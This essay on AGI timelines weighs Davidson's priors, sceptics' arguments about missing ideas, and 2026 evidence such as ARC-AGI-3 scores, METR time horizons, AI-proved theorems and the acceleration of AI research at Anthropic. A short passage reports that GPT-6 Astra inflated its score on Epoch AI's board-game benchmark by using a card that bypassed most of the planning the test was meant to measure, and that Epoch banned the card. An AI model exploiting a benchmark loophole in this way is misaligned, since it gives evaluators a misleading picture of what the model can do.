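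Only part of the growth in computing power is general progress. Between 1956 and 2020 the price of computing fell by about 11 orders of magnitude, mostly for reasons that had nothing to do with AGI. Davidson assumed it would fall by two more by 2036, a slightly slower rate. The rest of the growth had to come from higher spending. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and Davidson's assumptions for the largest AI system in 2036 ranged from $100 million to $100 billion. OpenAI had already passed the lower figure with GPT-4 in 2023.

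On the higher assumption, about two-thirds of the growth in computing power, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from companies spending more on AI. They spend more because they expect AI to be profitable, and better batteries or medicines have little to do with it. Cheaper chips do count in favour of AGI, but the recent jump in the yearly chance of AGI comes largely from a decision to spend money on AI in particular. It therefore matters how much of the growth in computing power comes from cheaper chips and how much from bigger budgets.

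### What critics said about the priors

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, warns that the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference to the conclusions. A reader of the LessWrong copy went further, calling the prior "useless" because they thought it made no sense to talk about a "first trial" of building AGI, let alone to give it a probability.

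Davidson can answer part of this. If you think there was a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years, you can divide those years into 20 yearly trials or 240 monthly ones and get practically the same forecast, provided you choose k to match. So you don't need a view about the first trial, but you do need one about the chance of AGI in the first 20 years. Someone who finds that chance meaningless too can't use the method.

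The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, objected that a final figure of 7.3% was far too precise for such vague inputs. Davidson now says that only the first digit is meaningful. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), feared that the framework leaves out too many important details. In Davidson's basic model, AGI is more likely to come in the first year of research than in any later one. If AGI was most likely to come several decades after 1956, the model could be roughly right about the middle of the forecast but badly wrong about the early part, which includes the small probability of AGI by 2036.

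Davidson tested this by supposing that AGI needs several separate achievements, so the chance of AGI starts near zero and rises for some decades. After about 35 years of research, this version's estimate differs from the basic model's by less than a factor of two. That is a fair answer if you don't know how many achievements remain. Davidson's method doesn't help estimate that number, because it leaves out everything researchers know about AI systems.

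Davidson acknowledges this omission and thought it made the near-term figures too high, since the AI systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI. The omission may now make them too low. The person in isolation since 1956 would put the chance of AGI within ten years at a few per cent without knowing that AI agents write software and prove famous theorems. Davidson meant the prior as a starting point, and someone who knows what AI can do in 2026 has a lot of evidence to add to it.

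A reader's comment on Davidson's forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* bears on whether general progress favours AGI. The reader objected that the same prior should work for other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, accurate forecasting ten or more years ahead, and "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends life faster than people age. Davidson agreed.

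Davidson's method can give different probabilities for different technologies, because one may have a different k, an earlier start date or a higher chance of being impossible. Alchemists, for example, failed for centuries to turn lead into gold. The number of trials per year also depends on how fast a technology's inputs are growing, and AI's have grown exceptionally fast. But when two technologies have the same k, start date and growth in inputs, the method gives them the same probability.

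It also gives them the same increase when all research speeds up. If research speeds up by 10%, the next ten years contain 11 trials instead of 10, and the chance of AGI rises from 2.6% to 2.9%. The chance of longevity escape velocity also rises from 2.6% to 2.9% if its k is 300 and it has 70 failed years behind it.

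## The case that even progress in AI does not show AGI is near

If Davidson's isolated forecaster learned that AI agents now write software and prove famous theorems, they would probably give a much higher chance of AGI within ten years. Some sceptics think the increase should be small because they extend the "closer to everything" objection to AI itself. In their view, the kind of AI we have would keep improving whether AGI was near or far, because it may not be on the path to AGI.

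### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

In the 1960s the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel noticed that AI researchers were treating early successes as proof that they were on a continuous path to their final goal. He called this the first-step fallacy. In a 2012 history of such fallacies, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, argued that anyone who calls a result a first step has already assumed that a successful last step exists. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared the optimists to people who claim that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

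A monkey that climbs a tree really does get a few metres closer to the moon. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a LessWrong post, makes the same point with Mount Everest. One reader commented that the summit would be a good place to launch a rocket from, since the air is thin and gravity is slightly weaker. Another described the opposite mistake of working directly on a problem without making progress, when work on neighbouring problems would reveal its key parts. Indirect work can therefore still help, but the first-step fallacy gives no way to tell when it will.

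Mitchell, a computer scientist, found the same habit in descriptions of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3, which people called steps towards something much larger. Two other mistakes make each step look bigger than it is. People assume that what is hard for them is hard for machines, though difficult mathematics is often easier for machines than walking down a crowded pavement. They also give programs and tests names that overstate what the programs can do. When programs outscored people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", headlines said computers were getting better than humans at reading.

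The best evidence for the sceptics is the record of past forecasts. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon expected that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A year later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Both had seen real progress and knew the field as well as anyone. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and when Mitchell finished a doctorate in 1990, the advice was to leave "artificial intelligence" off job applications. But Mitchell's list of optimists also includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in 2008 that human-level AI would come in the mid-2020s, a forecast that looks much better now than it did in 2021.

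Some of what Mitchell wrote about AI systems in 2021 is now out of date. Mitchell listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to build than people expected, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. Mitchell also described deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on data) as brittle, prone to shortcuts and poor at carrying concepts into new situations. That was fair to the systems of 2021, but it is not a reliable description of today's.

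Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the AI pioneer Seymour Papert ridiculed Dreyfus for doubting that a computer-controlled arm could move fast enough to play ping-pong. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. People need to know something about the path to AGI to say that a step does not lead there, just as they do to say that it does.

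*An Analogy For The State Of AI* (2020), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, compares AI research to the history of flight. Early research got people into the air with balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning then supplied an engine good enough for powered flight. Aeroplanes transformed war, trade and travel, and Brooks expects AI to change the world as much. But reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the moon. No improvement to aeroplanes will get anyone there, because it takes rockets, which work on different principles. We also don't know how strong gravity is in this analogy. If the Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit.

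Brooks concludes that human-level AI will be out of reach for "a long, long time". But if we don't know how strong the gravity in the analogy is, it could also be weak. The conclusion depends on deep learning being like an aeroplane rather than an early rocket, which the analogy assumes. Brooks admits to holding this belief before finding the analogy. A reader objected that the space between the Earth and the moon is empty, whereas there should be many useful partial minds between today's AI and human-level AI. The reader preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. People once thought that the molecules of living things required a vital force, but chemists gradually learned to make them, from the simple to the complex.

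### Which ideas are missing

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that people will first make AGI by combining a number of significant ideas about intelligence. Some of these already exist, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent, which improves a system through many small corrections. Benson-Tilsen believes, "though not super strongly", that we still lack some of the others. On this basis, Benson-Tilsen estimated in 2023 that AGI had a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40% to 45% chance of arriving in the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075, but described these numbers as little better than guesses. The estimates are for a demanding kind of AGI, a system that can work out how to work things out and so affect the world as much as humanity has.

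People often tell Benson-Tilsen that AGI could arrive at any time because the old obstacles are gone. He replies that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing stops it from doing so. Somebody has to know how to build it. Similarly, most computer programs don't improve themselves without limit, although nothing in particular prevents them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who expects AGI soon, objected that things that grow do succeed unless something blocks them. Breeders, for example, improved cattle for centuries without understanding genetics. Benson-Tilsen answers that breeders started with animals that evolution had already optimised, whereas AI developers have nothing comparable to select from. If developers had working copies of human brains to modify, they could expect AGI substantially sooner. This answer was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because developers today start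 from models that have learned from much of what people have written, and further training has brought out abilities that nobody designed by hand. A large part of the disagreement is over whether those models are a rich enough starting point.

Another version of the argument is that so many people are trying to build AGI that somebody will find whatever is missing. Benson-Tilsen accepts this as a reason to expect more ideas, but calls it an accounting mistake to conclude that we already have them. That is correct, but a forecaster needn't care much about the difference, because AGI could still come soon if the ideas arrive in three years.

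Benson-Tilsen is also wary of claims that "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning or self-play. In self-play, a system learns by playing against itself, which gives it unlimited data. It has been very successful in games such as chess. Evolution also produced intelligence through creatures competing with each other, but that competition was much richer than a program playing a board game against its own copy. The success of self-play in games therefore doesn't show that we have the method evolution used, since most examples of a category are not its most powerful ones.

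The most original part of the argument concerns what to learn from impressive results. When a system does something we thought required general intelligence, we should raise our estimate of how intelligent it is. We should also lower our estimate of how much general intelligence the task required, which Benson-Tilsen thinks people forget to do. Suppose you give a 10% chance that a system is generally intelligent and, independently, an 80% chance that proving hard theorems requires general intelligence. A generally intelligent system is sure to prove the theorem. A system without general intelligence has a 50% chance if the task doesn't require it, and no chance if it does. The system then proves the theorem:

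probability of the proof = 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.19

probability that the system is generally intelligent = 0.1 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 53%

probability that the task requires general intelligence = (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ 0.19 ≈ 42%

Someone who forgot the second update would still be 80% sure that the task requires general intelligence, and would expect too much of the system on other tasks. Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to expect this mistake with language models. When a person talks fluently about a branch of mathematics, we can infer that they recognise its structures in new places and can modify them. A model can be fluent without these abilities, because developers train models on tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in data.

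### Nine parts out of ten

Someone can think AI lacks a key ability and still expect AGI soon. In a LessWrong discussion from the time of GPT-4, one participant thought that language models had no fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, and that getting it would require a breakthrough. The participant still expected AGI in under ten years. Another reader asked why it wouldn't take decades, since there seemed to have been almost no progress on fluid intelligence. The participant replied that if a technology needs ten components and people have worked out how to build nine over the decades, hardly anyone would call it far off just because there had been "zero progress" on the tenth.

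The reader wasn't convinced, because we don't know from the example how hard the tenth component is. It might be harder than the others, or might turn out to consist of many components. To see how much this matters, suppose researchers work on one component at a time and have a 20% chance of finishing it in any given year, so each takes five years on average.

| The tenth component | Average wait | Chance within ten years |
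|---|---|---|
| Like the other nine | 5 years | 89% |
| One component, five times as hard | 25 years | 34% |
| Really five components, one after another | 25 years | 3% |

The average wait is the same in the last two cases, but the chance of success next year is not. A lucky idea might solve a single hard problem by then, but five problems in a row almost certainly won't be solved that soon. If researchers had worked on all ten components at once, the time between solving the ninth and solving the last would be about a third of the total on average, even if the last was no harder than the rest. If the components differed in difficulty, the last would probably be among the hardest.

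The participant's better argument was that the nine finished components make the tenth easier. Earlier researchers might have needed a complete theory of thought to build a general intelligence, but with large neural networks and an automatic way to train them, a modest change to the design might be enough.

Developments over the past two years partly support both sides. Models can now reason through unfamiliar problems much better than GPT-4 could, so the component that seemed to be missing has largely arrived, well within the ten years. Yet people who work on AGI still name missing components, usually starting with continual learning. Either the tenth component had several parts or nobody had a complete list of what was needed.

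### Six unsolved problems

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, compiled such a list in November 2025. It contains hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard held that language models had made no progress on any of them, and in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. The list names particular abilities, so readers can check how much each has changed in the year since.

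Generalisation is the ability to cope with situations that the training data didn't cover. The ARC Prize Foundation tests something close to this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Soon after the test launched in March 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 7.78% on 9 July, 30.16% on 24 July and 99.95% on 2 September, the last by OpenAI's GPT-6 family.

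ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that the model is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most real-world tasks. The result also depended on the setup around the model. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

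The same games bear on data efficiency, or how much experience a system needs to learn. Bouchard's main example was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which needed 60,000 years of play against itself to reach the top league. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Astra had trained on an enormous amount of data before it saw the first game, so Bouchard is still right about learning from scratch. But after that training, it could learn a new game of this kind with no more experience than a person needs.

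Even learning from scratch may be less of a problem than it looked. Abram Demski, who argued for short timelines in the 2025 exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which teams train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. With some design changes and repeated passes over the data, these models reach the level of GPT-2, from 2019.

Bouchard's example of hierarchical planning is making a sandwich, which includes getting the bread, which includes walking to the kitchen and stepping over the cat. AI agents already divide long software projects into smaller jobs. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* is a harder test. It uses a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness because models are unlikely to have memorised it. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. Frontier models now score above the median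 human on average and occasionally match the best human players. GPT-6 Astra did especially well after finding a way to use one card to avoid much of the planning, so Epoch AI banned the card. Planning over several hours in a world of fixed rules is therefore within reach for AI, but the benchmark does not test whether a robot could carry out a physical task like making the sandwich.

Continual learning has progressed less. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gave models sequences of related tasks, such as 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. A model that learned the labels early could answer later questions with fewer queries. The paper compared each system with a copy that started afresh on every task, and the best system captured only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Models often held on to early mistakes despite feedback. Products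 built to give models a memory did worse than leaving the whole history in the model's context. This is a good example of Benson-Tilsen's warning that having some kind of ability isn't the same as having its full power.

Those were the models of early 2026, and newer ones learn more from practice. In July, Epoch AI found that models gained nothing from extra playthroughs of the board game, or even got worse. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the 21 objectives after ten playthroughs than after two, and other leading models gained two or three. The models improve by taking better notes, while their weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training, stay the same.

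Changing the weights is harder because new knowledge tends to damage old knowledge. Google researchers have proposed a "sleep" phase in which a model moves recent experience into newly added parts, as DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi* reports. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model that edited its own weights and raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Sholto Douglas, a prominent researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. With a few weeks of the year left, note-taking is useful,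 but calling it a satisfying solution would be generous.

Reliability matters because errors compound over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it does so 90% of the time. Bouchard thinks each further improvement of this kind is often out of reach in practice. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide) still describes AI in October 2026 as capable of basic logical mistakes and confident wrong answers. The problem is much smaller where a computer can check the work, as with formal proofs and much software, because the system can discard a bad step and try again. Such checks are rarely available for legal advice or running a company.

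Learning from video is the item with the least sign of change. A language model can list the most likely next words, but nobody can usefully do the same for the next frames of a film, and Bouchard thinks that predicting video well would require understanding how physical things behave. Video generators now produce convincing clips, so prediction isn't hopeless, but people testing models in 2026 still have to allow for the models' poor vision. Epoch AI chose a game that required very little spatial reasoning, so that weak vision wouldn't hold them back, and added a text-based tool for finding routes.

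### Predictions that failed

Bouchard's strongest claim was that language models had produced trillions of words without one correct and novel idea in any academic field, and that even a million times more training might not change this. Demski, though far more optimistic, also found that models failed when asked for new theorems. Their proofs looked plausible but usually assumed what they were meant to prove, and newer versions only made the errors harder to spot. Benson-Tilsen cited poor performance on novel tasks as a reason to think that current designs were not the beginnings of a strong mind. All of these descriptions of what AI can do are out of date. In November 2026, as the Hindustan Times reported, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann Hypothesis.

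Bouchard wrote that generalisation may be the main measure of progress towards AGI, and that by this measure there had been little progress in ten years. Anyone who accepts the measure has to count 2026 as a year of great progress. Bouchard also cited a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up one kind of training by as much again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. That may be right, but it would limit only one way of improving models.

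AI's success in mathematics weakens Benson-Tilsen's position less, because that position already held that AI might master mathematics early, since proofs are easy to score. If that is the explanation, AI should do best where a computer can judge the result and lag where success is slow to appear or hard to define, as in running a school or choosing which questions a science should ask. This pattern has held so far. If AI became equally good at such work, that would be strong evidence against the view.

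Sceptics cannot indefinitely respond to each AI success by deciding that the task required less general intelligence than everyone thought. That was a reasonable conclusion about chess. But if they conclude the same about mathematics, programming, law and management in turn, an AI that does all of them matches people across almost all intellectual work, which is AGI on the usual definitions. It may still fall short of Benson-Tilsen's AGI, which must be able to find new ways of finding things out.

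The claim that AGI needs new ideas has held up better than the claim that those ideas will arrive slowly. Demski points out that developers have already changed their methods twice. In 2022 they began training models on human judgements of the models' answers, and in 2024 they began rewarding chains of reasoning that led to answers a computer could check. Sceptics may well have been right that simply enlarging the older models would hit a limit, but the two new methods came within two years of each other, and neither required a theory of intelligence.

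In the same debate Mateusz, an audience member, compared this to a game of whack-a-mole. A sceptic names a shortcoming, an optimist finds a remedy, and the sceptic names another, so we should expect shortcomings that nobody has thought of yet. Demski accepts that there may be more, but replies that AI developers can try again whenever they fail. If models become good enough at AI research, they can also help with the remaining problems, even while they lag behind people in other ways.

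Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects AGI soon but thinks some ideas may still be missing. In a January 2026 interview with Big Technology, he said AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning and memory. In December 2025 he had expected AGI in five to ten years, and by October 2026, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected it in two to three. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, describes this confidence as baffling in someone who seems unsure of everything that is missing. It suggests splitting AGI into separate research problems and asking people to forecast each one. A forecast made this way in November 2025, using Bouchard's list and level of confidence, would have proved far too pessimistic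 about generalisation within ten months, though it might still be right about video.

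## The case that evidence from AI itself shows AGI is near

Many people who expect AGI soon agree that faster chips and better medicines are weak evidence for it, and point instead to progress in AI itself. The same models have improved at many unrelated tasks, the tasks they can finish have become much longer, and AI now speeds up AI research. The "closer to everything" objection doesn't apply to this evidence, because it supports AGI being near much more than it supports fusion power being near. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the same results would be if AGI were still far off.

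### Progress on many tasks at once

IBM built Deep Blue to play chess, and getting better at chess would never have taught it to write a letter. Better chess programs were therefore little evidence of whether AGI was near. Language models are different because developers train one system and it improves at law, chemistry and programming together. In a 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski compared successive models to stages of school. By that rough measure, GPT-1 wrote like an elementary school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a high school student in 2020, and GPT-4 like an undergraduate studying every subject in 2023.

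If each ability needed its own invention, abilities would mostly arrive one at a time. Improvement across unrelated tasks suggests that developers have found a general method, which would make it more likely that AGI is near. But Demski grants that the school comparison doesn't prove much. Early models learned mostly from text that people wrote, and Benson-Tilsen pointed out that progress could therefore stop somewhere in the human range. Results that go beyond what people had worked out are better evidence, and the clearest ones in 2026 came from mathematics.

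The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026 people using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions, which makes the conjecture false in all higher dimensions too. To check it, you compute the determinant and show that the map turns two different lists into the same one, which means no other map can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that it was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up by brute force. The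 difficulty was in choosing where to look among infinitely many maps.

To prove the Riemann Hypothesis, Levent Alpöge and Claude needed a different kind of argument, one that covered infinitely many points at once. The hypothesis is that all the points where a certain function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on one line. Checking individual points could have disproved it by finding another one off the line, but could not have proved it. According to *AI #196* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the 17-million-line proof to 76,000 lines, and Google has begun to produce proofs as well.

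In the 2025 debate, both sides agreed that models usually failed when asked for anything new in mathematics. Demski expected that training models on proofs would eventually lead them to invent new abstractions as they reasoned. Demski took Benson-Tilsen to expect that the models of 2027 might have memorised every research paper and still be unable to write one. The proofs of 2026 were far more likely if Demski was right about the effect of training on proofs. They are weaker evidence against the view that AGI needs missing ideas, because that view already allowed for early success in mathematics.

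### How long a task AI can finish

Famous proofs show AI at its best, but METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures how well AI does more ordinary technical work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it succeeds at 50% of the time, where length is how long the task typically takes people. They collected about 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people from a second to many hours. They timed skilled people on many of the tasks, estimated the times for the rest, and gave the same tasks to the models. They then fitted a curve showing how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

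A horizon of five hours means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours. The model itself usually takes much less time.

METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks early in 2026, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for the newest kind of training. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated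 AI capabilities (again)* (2026), that prediction already felt much too conservative.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), published on 20 November, adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the earlier plot as four months and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. If the time horizon doubled every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, it would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in about May 2027. If it doubled every seven months, it would reach 167 hours in spring 2028. METR's original extrapolation gave 2030.

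An AGI could presumably handle work of any length, so the length of tasks AI can complete has to become very long before AGI arrives. That length must be growing fast now if AGI is near, whereas if AGI is far, it might grow slowly, or grow fast and then stall. Fast growth is therefore evidence that AGI is near, but it is strong evidence only if such growth would rarely stall short of AGI.

METR's own researchers are cautious about its time-horizon estimates. In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors says that the margin of error for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Extrapolation adds more uncertainty.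 In one well-known model of AI timelines, the date at which AI can fully automate coding moves between 2028 and 2050 depending only on how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last, which nobody can estimate well.

### Whether the right update is zero

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the method has too many faults to be very informative. The tasks are tidier than real work, and on the messier half of them no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. About a third of the tasks in the collection that METR drew on most have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin thinks the human completion times are a bigger problem. METR found the testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and used about three successful attempts per task. It paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more, although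 there were bonuses for speed. When METR compared testers with engineers who maintained the code they were working on, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. If the human times are too long, METR has overestimated the models' time horizons.

A common defence is that overestimating task times doesn't affect the trend, because if every estimate is ten times too long, the doubling time is still the same. Witkin replies that the errors are probably larger for long tasks. An expert and a newcomer might both need a minute for a one-minute task, but the expert might finish a "ten-hour" task in one hour.

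Growth in horizons from 1 minute to 12 hours is a factor of 720, or about 9.5 doublings. If an error like that meant experts would need only a tenth of the measured time on the longest tasks, the true growth would be a factor of 72, or about 6.2 doublings. The doubling time would be about six months instead of four. That is a serious correction, but horizons would still be growing about fourfold a year.

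Other checks suggest that the speed of the trend is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks to METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people who failed a task, and so would have needed longer, made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, the opposite of the correction Witkin wants. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger testers had taken the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. The check also doesn't account for models having seen the solutions.

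*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, across 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes progress look too fast while models were crossing the 2-to-30-minute range. Recent models are well past that range, so this effect doesn't explain their gains.

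A reader commenting on Witkin's essay in Transformer objected that the graph must contain some information, so the correct update couldn't be zero. Witkin answered, "I am in fact claiming that the proper update is zero". Someone who doubted that AI was getting better at software engineering could learn that from the graph, but Witkin thinks that nobody doubts it any more and that the graph is too noisy to show how fast AI is improving.

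The graph would justify no update only if it were equally likely whether AGI was near or far. Witkin is right that evidence everyone expected can't change anyone's view much. But people disagreed about the speed, and Cotra, who knows the method well, underestimated it. The graph justifies a smaller update than its enthusiasts make, perhaps much smaller, but the checks on the doubling time are good reasons to make one.

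### Why the trend might continue

Even a perfect measurement of a trend wouldn't show that it will continue until AGI. In the 2025 debate, Demski gave roughly even odds of a self-improving general intelligence by 2029, and later 60% by 2030. Benson-Tilsen thought there was less than a 4% chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030. As he reconstructed the usual argument, AI keeps succeeding at new tasks, and although it may still be much worse at truly creative ones, current research will soon produce systems that succeed at those too. He asked what justified the last step, because a trend on familiar tasks needn't extend to creative ones.

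Demski answered that both recent changes in training had raised the limit on what models could learn. A model that only imitates human text can at best do what people write about a lot. Training on human judgements raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, and training on checkable answers raised it to what anyone can test, which can include tasks far beyond human ability. A model that combined existing knowledge well enough could in principle reach every conclusion that follows from that knowledge.

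Demski also cited an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski took this as a small sign of creativity that might grow. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a label to an idea it already had. Children do something harder when they form the idea of a chair for themselves and learn the word later.

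Benson-Tilsen's best point was that models learn from the results of mathematical discovery but not the process, because mathematicians publish finished proofs and hardly ever write down the false starts, half-ideas and small habits of thought that led to them. Demski accepted this but didn't expect it to take decades to overcome. The proofs of 2026 support Demski, at least for mathematics. A model that can try many lines of reasoning and check which ones work can produce false starts of its own.

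Demski also answered that AI only needs to become good at AI research, not match people at everything. If it takes over programming and running experiments, researchers will have more time to think and new training methods will come faster. The better systems that result can then gain the abilities that are still missing. On this view, shortcomings in other areas are weaker evidence that AGI is far off.

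Benson-Tilsen replied that having ten times as much spare time would not let someone come up with the ideas AGI needs ten times as often. Most people never have such an idea, he argued, while a genius has several in a lifetime. He also thought the companies weren't working on those ideas: "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" Demski objected that much of computing doesn't work like this. People can usually make an algorithm much faster by finding several small improvements, and AI researchers learn quickly whether an idea works because they can try it. Demski also asked why the remaining progress should be so different from the progress so far. Neither of them settled that question, which is very close to the whole disagreement.

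### AI that speeds up AI research

Little data on Demski's claim existed in 2025, but a good deal more does now. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, ending on 29 October 2026, to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

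The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted, as Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI). METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from using AI, though it is very unsure of this number.

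Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model reported much larger gains, estimating that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. But a twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, all the work would take 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12, or about half, of the original time.

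Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster.

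Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. One reason to give it weight is that the result surprised METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

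There are also reasons to discount the figure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

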